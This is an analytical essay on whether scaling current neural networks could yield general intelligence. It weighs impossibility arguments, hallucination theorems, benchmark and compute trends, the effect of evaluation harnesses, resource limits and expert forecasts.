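With random strings, GPT-5 made every decision correctly but gave 25 wrong explanations. Dong and colleagues infer that it can't improve further, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100 per cent. But training lowers the loss, which stays above zero even after every answer is right. The network that learned addition modulo 113 developed its general method after it had fitted all its training sums. Developers can also train a model on the explanations themselves.

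Another part of the argument concerns softmax, which makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. If all A are B and all B are C, both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow, at least on Aristotle's assumption that the groups aren't empty. A model can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100 per cent as the next word. This is true, but these probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each word, not whether each conclusion is valid. A model asked about each conclusion separately can answer yes both times with near certainty.

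Their other experiments used Euler Net, a convolutional network that receives the premises as pictures of circles. It scored 99.8 per cent on its standard test but only 56 per cent on randomly drawn circles. Repeated training on its own errors raised the second score to 97.8 per cent. On 14,000 new problems built from a dictionary of word relations, it scored 76 per cent overall, with perfect scores on eight of the 24 valid forms. These results are good reasons to distrust a high score on a test that resembles the training data.

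Dong and colleagues also argue that training could never cover every misleading picture. After they trained Euler Net to reject pictures with a missing circle, it sometimes completed half-circles and sometimes ignored them. They say that adding half-circles to the training data would leave an endless series of new borderline cases, such as three-quarter circles. But a network that generalises doesn't need an example of every case. People also have no exact point at which a broken circle stops looking like a circle, so by this argument they couldn't reason symbolically either. Dong and colleagues themselves cite work reporting that the content of a syllogism affects how both people and language models judge its logic.

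No impossibility theorem can hold for the 256 forms themselves, because a small network can learn a 256-entry table that records whether each form is valid and gives a standard counterexample for each invalid one. The hard part is recognising a form however it is worded. How well training achieves this is an empirical question, and Dong and colleagues do not prove a limit on it.

Dong and colleagues' argument also covers very little of what current systems do. They say that written steps help with long chains of reasoning but not with single steps such as syllogisms, but a model can break up a syllogism too. Its three terms can be drawn as overlapping circles with seven regions, each empty or occupied, which gives 128 cases. The model can write these out and look for one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Dong and colleagues also do not discuss models that call a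 proof checker, which could reject a wrong explanation and let the model try again.

They have built a neural network that handles syllogisms by arranging spheres in space, without any training data. So their claim is about what networks can learn through training, rather than what networks can compute.

### Understanding and complex systems

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, makes the broader claim that current neural networks cannot produce general intelligence at any scale because their architecture is insufficient for genuine understanding. Bui presents the argument as conceptual and draws on philosophy, neuroscience and learning theory.

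Bui calls networks "static function approximators" and says that the universal approximation theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. That criticism is fair, since the theorem doesn't cover network size, training or the structure of the solution. But fixed weights don't confine a system to simple functions. A Turing machine's rule table is also fixed, and a transformer with fixed weights can simulate a Turing machine if it writes out its steps.

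The claim about understanding depends on what understanding is. Bui cites John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules isn't enough for understanding. Even if he was right, the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so the argument sets no limit on performance. It also leaves open why neurons that follow physical laws should be enough. To turn Bui's claim into a theorem, someone would have to define understanding precisely and name a task that requires it.

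Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call general AI mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning even a very long record of the past need not represent what comes next. The argument assumes that acting intelligently in such a world requires a model that captures its behaviour. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this assumption some support, but the accuracy it requires depends on the agent's goals and how often the agent may fail. People manage in the same surroundings with very imperfect predictions, as farmers do when they grow crops without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead.

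Landgrebe and Smith can answer that brains do something no computer can reproduce. This is why they also dispute the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. If the principle is false in a way that matters for brains, their conclusion could still be right. Whether it is false in that way is a question about physics that the unpredictability of complex systems doesn't settle.

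### Theorems about false statements

Other theorems show that language models must sometimes be wrong. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues treat the truth as a function that assigns a correct answer to every question. They prove that for any list of models a computer can generate, there is a computable truth function for which every model on the list answers infinitely many questions incorrectly.

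The proof constructs the truth from the models' answers. It makes the correct answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differ from both model 1's and model 2's, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on every question from the fifth onwards. The proof relies on the assumption that the truth may be anything, including a function designed to contradict the models. The same construction works on a list of people, provided a computer could in principle predict their answers. It shows that nobody can know everything, which does not rule out general intelligence.

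Adam Kalai and colleagues proved something more informative in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare generating true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Leaving out correction terms, they show that for a pretrained model

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling true from false

If the model's probabilities misclassify 10 per cent of a balanced set of true and false statements, at least about 20 per cent of the statements it generates will be false. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theorem predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

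This bound applies only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its statements occur in the data, and if the model answers instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid all such errors by answering from a fixed list of facts and otherwise saying it doesn't know. They argue that common tests discourage admitting ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the same guess loses 2.6 points on average.

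People can't work out a stranger's birthday either. A typical professional makes false statements, so the practical definition of general intelligence doesn't require a system to avoid them all. Frequent errors would matter if they made the system worse than that professional, but the theorems don't prove that they must have this effect.

### What worst-case results rule out

Most of these mathematical results show that every learner or model fails on some problem. The no-free-lunch theorem and the NP-completeness of training small networks are of this kind too. Such results rule out a method guaranteed to work on every problem, but they leave open how well a method does on the problems that arise in practice. For example, 3-SAT is NP-complete, but a fast method solves every case in which each condition involves only two variables.

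Intractability results also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, but they don't give the size at which a problem becomes too hard. Modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard in practice, so *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) more accurately observes that advances in computing, including AI, have delivered most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Cryptographers design their problems to have no structure that a learner could exploit, whereas language and images have a great deal.

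A limit on learning is more informative when it specifies both the task and the training method. The result on hidden parities specifies both, since it applies to gradient descent with large batches on data that omit the intermediate steps. An equally specific result about scaling would have to identify a human ability, show that it involves solving a problem like hidden parity, and show that neither human text nor rewards for partial success supply the missing steps.

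## Weighing the record of improvement with scale

Without a proof either way, the case for scaling rests on past results. These are stronger than most people expected two years ago, but developers change many things besides size from one model to the next.

### The latest measurements

| Measure | Earlier best | Latest best |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
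| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | 110 minutes (o3, April 2025) | About 17 hours (April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests into one score, so it can still distinguish between models that have mastered any single test. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The latest figure, from Globaia, which republishes Epoch's scores, implies a rise of 24 points in 15 months, or 19 a year, but nearly all of the excess over the earlier trend dates from the last five months.

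METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the system should succeed in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Globaia, it has doubled every 129 days since 2023.

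METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the latest value is already above that limit. METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if its suite includes enough tasks the model fails. It extended the suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026), but within months the best models exceeded the range that the new version could measure reliably.

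FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so the two scores in the table are not strictly comparable. The 98 per cent is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch's own figure is almost the same. With scores this high, the test can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

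ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on Tsvi's question of why past successes should extend to truly novel tasks. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels under the more favourable of two testing conditions.

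This makes it much harder to say that AI systems fail whenever a task is new. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, does not consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence. Learning over longer periods may be harder. In July, before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to improve with experience at a complex board game.

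### GPT-5 and training computation

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored about 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, released in March 2023. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pretraining computation. GPT-5 followed five months later and scored another 12 points higher. Yet Epoch estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the training that follows pretraining.

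OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an estimate. If it is right, the largest gain of that period did not come from a larger training run. GPT-5 also writes a chain of thought before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not, so part of the gain came from extra computation at answer time.

Other pairs of models in Epoch's table separate the causes somewhat better. The model sizes and amounts of training text are the developers' published figures.

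| What changed | Models compared | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8.75 times the parameters, same amount of text | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 10.1 |
| 5.8 times the parameters, same amount of text | Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 3.5 |
| Newer methods and text, similar training computation | Llama 2 (70 billion) to Llama 3 (8 billion) | 2.8 |
| Largely synthetic text, about 1/45 of the computation | Llama 3.1 (405 billion) to Phi-4 (14 billion) | 2.1 |
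| Reinforcement learning and longer answers, same base model | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 |
| More computation per answer | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by several points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because R1 improved on V3 by as much as Llama had improved with several times more parameters, for about 5 per cent more spending. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and the additional cost of R1 at $294,000. The Phi-4 comparison suggests that well-chosen text can replace a great deal of computation, although text written to resemble test questions would also raise scores.

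The Llama 3.1 models' scores also give a rough estimate of the effect of scale, rising by 5 to 11 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Globaia estimates that training computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which would add three to eight points a year at those rates. The index has risen by 14 to 19 points a year, so scale in this narrow sense would account for between a sixth and a little over half of the progress.

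This estimate is crude. The Llama models differed only in their number of parameters, and increasing the training text as well should help more. They also score well below today's best models on the index, and a point may be easier or harder to gain at that level. Still, Epoch's separate trend for models without reasoning leads to a similar estimate. The best score among those models rose by only 6 points a year, and that includes improvements in method as well as growth in computation.

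### Astra and the software around it

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, which are programs that pass a game to a model and return its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
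|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in every cell, so further training explains none of the differences. In the standard harness, the score depends heavily on computation at answer time, though oddly it is higher with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning usually level off. In the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points.

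The harness does not account for all of Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar change that tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but left it far from perfect. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and Astra scored 55 points higher two months later. OpenAI credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed.

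Very small networks have also done well on earlier versions of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results from networks with no pretraining and 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. These networks can solve only puzzles of this kind, but their success makes a good score weak evidence that size is important. A good score is still evidence that trained networks can solve such puzzles.

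### An experiment that would isolate scale

A proper test would hold everything constant except scale. Researchers would train, say, five models with the same design, mixture of text and reinforcement learning method, each with ten times the computation of the one before. Every model would get the same harness and the same number of written tokens per answer. Other researchers would write the test problems after training had ended and name in advance the abilities they expected to appear. The four smaller models together would use only about 11 per cent as much computation as the largest.

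The experiment should also train models of each size with an older method, because scale and training method may increase each other's effects. In an invented example, the two together raise a score from 100 to 120.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 102 |
| Large model | 105 | 120 |

If the developer enlarges the model first, scale adds 5 points and the new method adds 15. In the opposite order, the new method adds 2 and scale adds 18. The share due to scale is 25 or 90 per cent depending on the order, and neither figure is more correct. This problem applies to any claim that scale caused some percentage of progress, including the rough estimate from the Llama models.

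In practice, the benefit of a training method can depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the computation transformers save compared with older recurrent networks grows with the size of the training run. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at language prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012 because of better methods. But they concluded that growth in computation had contributed more to the overall improvement. Their analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

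The closest existing experiments are the training runs behind the scaling laws and model families such as Pythia, in which every model was trained on the same text in the same order. These experiments isolate scale well, but they mainly measure prediction loss and performance on simple tasks. Their models are also much smaller than today's best and were trained without reinforcement learning. No developer appears to have published the full experiment with a modern training method.

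METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the causes of progress at the company, drawing on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

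Even this result is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

If METR is right, the idea of scaling "by itself" becomes harder to apply. A larger network might help researchers find a new method that leads to general intelligence, in which case scale would have been an important cause but not enough on its own.

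### What extrapolation can justify

Extrapolation is most reliable when it forecasts the same quantity that was measured and doesn't reach far beyond the record. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.3 doublings above METR's 17 hours. The horizon would reach a month in about June 2027 at 129 days per doubling, or in March 2028 at the older rate of seven months per doubling. Both dates are reasonable estimates for software tasks like those METR uses.

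Without a mechanism, we can't tell from the data which rate will continue. Recent progress may have been fast because reinforcement learning started from a very small share of computation. Suppose it used 1 per cent of a developer's computing budget and grew 25-fold a year, while the whole budget grew fivefold. Its share would be 5 per cent after one year and 25 per cent after two, and would reach 100 per cent during the third. From then on it could grow only as fast as the budget, and progress would slow even though nothing had gone wrong.

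METR's data on Anthropic fit two mechanisms that imply different amounts of progress in 2027. If AI assistance produced a one-time jump in speed, the year would contain about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years of progress, according to Globaia. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but this conclusion rests mostly on that assumption.

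Even the evidence for acceleration depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out.

Extrapolating from the tasks in the record cannot establish how networks will perform on other kinds of tasks. METR's finding about Anthropic mainly concerns work with clear right answers, as does most of the record. A trend line also cannot establish what level of performance amounts to general intelligence. Nobody knows which score on Epoch's index, if any, corresponds to a typical professional's performance across all kinds of mental work.

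### Data, power and money

Growth in training computation must slow at some point. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a network of 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations. According to Globaia, no publicly announced training run has yet passed 10^27 operations. At fivefold growth a year, going from 10^27 to 2.7 × 10^28 would take about two years.

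Developers can get more training out of the limited supply of human text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as using new text. Four times as many tokens allow 16 times as much computation, enough for almost two more years of growth. Synthetic text may add more, and in reinforcement learning, models train on their own attempts. A shortage of human text is therefore a greater problem for the pretraining claim than for the broad claim.

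In another 2024 analysis, Epoch AI considered how electric power, chips, data and delays within very large computer clusters could limit training runs. It found that power was the tightest limit and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. By the refitted scaling law, bringing the loss within 0.01 nats of its floor would take 15 times as many operations. So if general intelligence requires nearly perfect prediction, known methods are unlikely to deliver it by 2030.

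Money has been less of a constraint than sceptics expected. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times so far in 2026. That revenue pays for more computation, but annual spending of $100 billion that tripled every year would exceed the world's economic output within seven years.

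METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Better methods can also reduce the need for resources. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### The argument from the brain

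Supporters often say that the human brain proves the approach can work. Scott Alexander, for example, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that general AI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is a neural network and has general intelligence. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, since this seems a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning on computer hardware.

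If the brain's abilities come from its network of neurons, the first part of the argument is sound and refutes the claim that no network could be generally intelligent. The second part needs evidence that backpropagation can do what the brain's learning does, and the brain's existence doesn't provide that evidence.

In 1989 Francis Crick explained why the brain probably does not use standard backpropagation. In the two-parameter network v × w × x, the derivative for w depends on v. To adjust one connection in the same way, the brain would need information about the strength of another connection further along, but nerve signals travel mainly in one direction. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks can often learn even if a fixed random number replaces v in the backward pass, because the forward weights adapt to it. Such methods have done much worse than backpropagation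 on large image collections. The brain may approximate gradient descent in some other way, but neuroscientists have not settled this.

One piece of evidence does suggest that brains and machines share an algorithm. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, in the 1980s, and that researchers later found it in the brain's dopamine system. The method specifies a learning signal, the difference between successive predictions of reward, but not how the brain assigns credit to billions of individual connections.

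Brains also do not start from random weights. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, far too few to list the strengths of some 100 trillion connections, so learning must set most of them. But 6 billion bits are enough to encode useful wiring and specialised learning rules, and newborns prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth. Abbe and Sandon's theorem also depends on what the initial weights contain.

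The difference in experience between human and machine drivers is another reason for caution. A writer in Transformer learned to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. If the writer averaged 30 miles an hour, the cars have had over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, but it still suggests that people learn in a way that current training does not reproduce.

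### Who expects what

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. This is good evidence that the strong claim was a minority view in the field, but weaker evidence about whether the claim is true, because reasoning models were then only months old and respondents could interpret "current approaches" differently.

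Many prominent doubters reject a narrower claim than their critics suppose. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His alternative is a network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every word or pixel. He trains it by gradient descent, so he disputes the pretraining claim but not the power of backpropagation.

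Ilya Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He has said that current models generalise much worse than people do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go. He thought scaling would be at least a key component of general intelligence and might be all of it, though he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

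The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is "another new architecture to find", as large an advance as the transformer was. Marcus reads this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim to know how to build general intelligence. But expecting a better architecture to exist doesn't imply that the present one must fail. OpenAI later made a bolder claim, saying in September that Astra probably marks the onset of general intelligence, which it defines as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

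François Chollet argued in 2019 that unlimited training data can produce skill at any task, so intelligence should mean how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, accordingly asks whether a system can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system could meet OpenAI's definition without learning that efficiently.

Scott Alexander argues that even if language models need replacing, the delay may be short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long a situation will last from how long it has lasted already:

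chance that no comparable advance comes within t years = a / (a + t)

Here a is the number of years since the last such advance. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50 per cent chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important advance, and a 25 per cent chance of one within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance that large within about five years. Developers already have the computers to scale up a new design quickly, so he expects little further delay.

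This is a fair answer to anyone who takes "we need a new paradigm" to mean "not for decades", but the numbers deserve less weight. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, and the formula assumes one advance will be enough. He answers the worry that discoveries get harder by saying that the number of researchers is growing at an unprecedented rate.

### How earlier predictions fared

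Sceptics have often been wrong about particular limits. LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. Marcus wrote in *Breaking news* that driverless cars were "still just demos", a description that Waymo's 200 million miles have made out of date. ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people in unfamiliar games, but Astra disproved this six months after the test appeared.

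Marcus's more general argument has held up better. He cited research in which models needed exponentially more data to improve linearly, and scaling laws also predict diminishing returns. Progress continued because developers increased computation exponentially and also found better methods, which Marcus had said they would need.

Enthusiasts have a mixed record too. In the late 1950s the New York Times described Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a machine that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. More recently, GPT-4.5 disappointed those who expected larger pretraining runs to be enough. People who expected rapid progress from all sources combined have done better, and some recent forecasts were too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, even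 the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4 per cent chance of progress as fast as METR reported in November.
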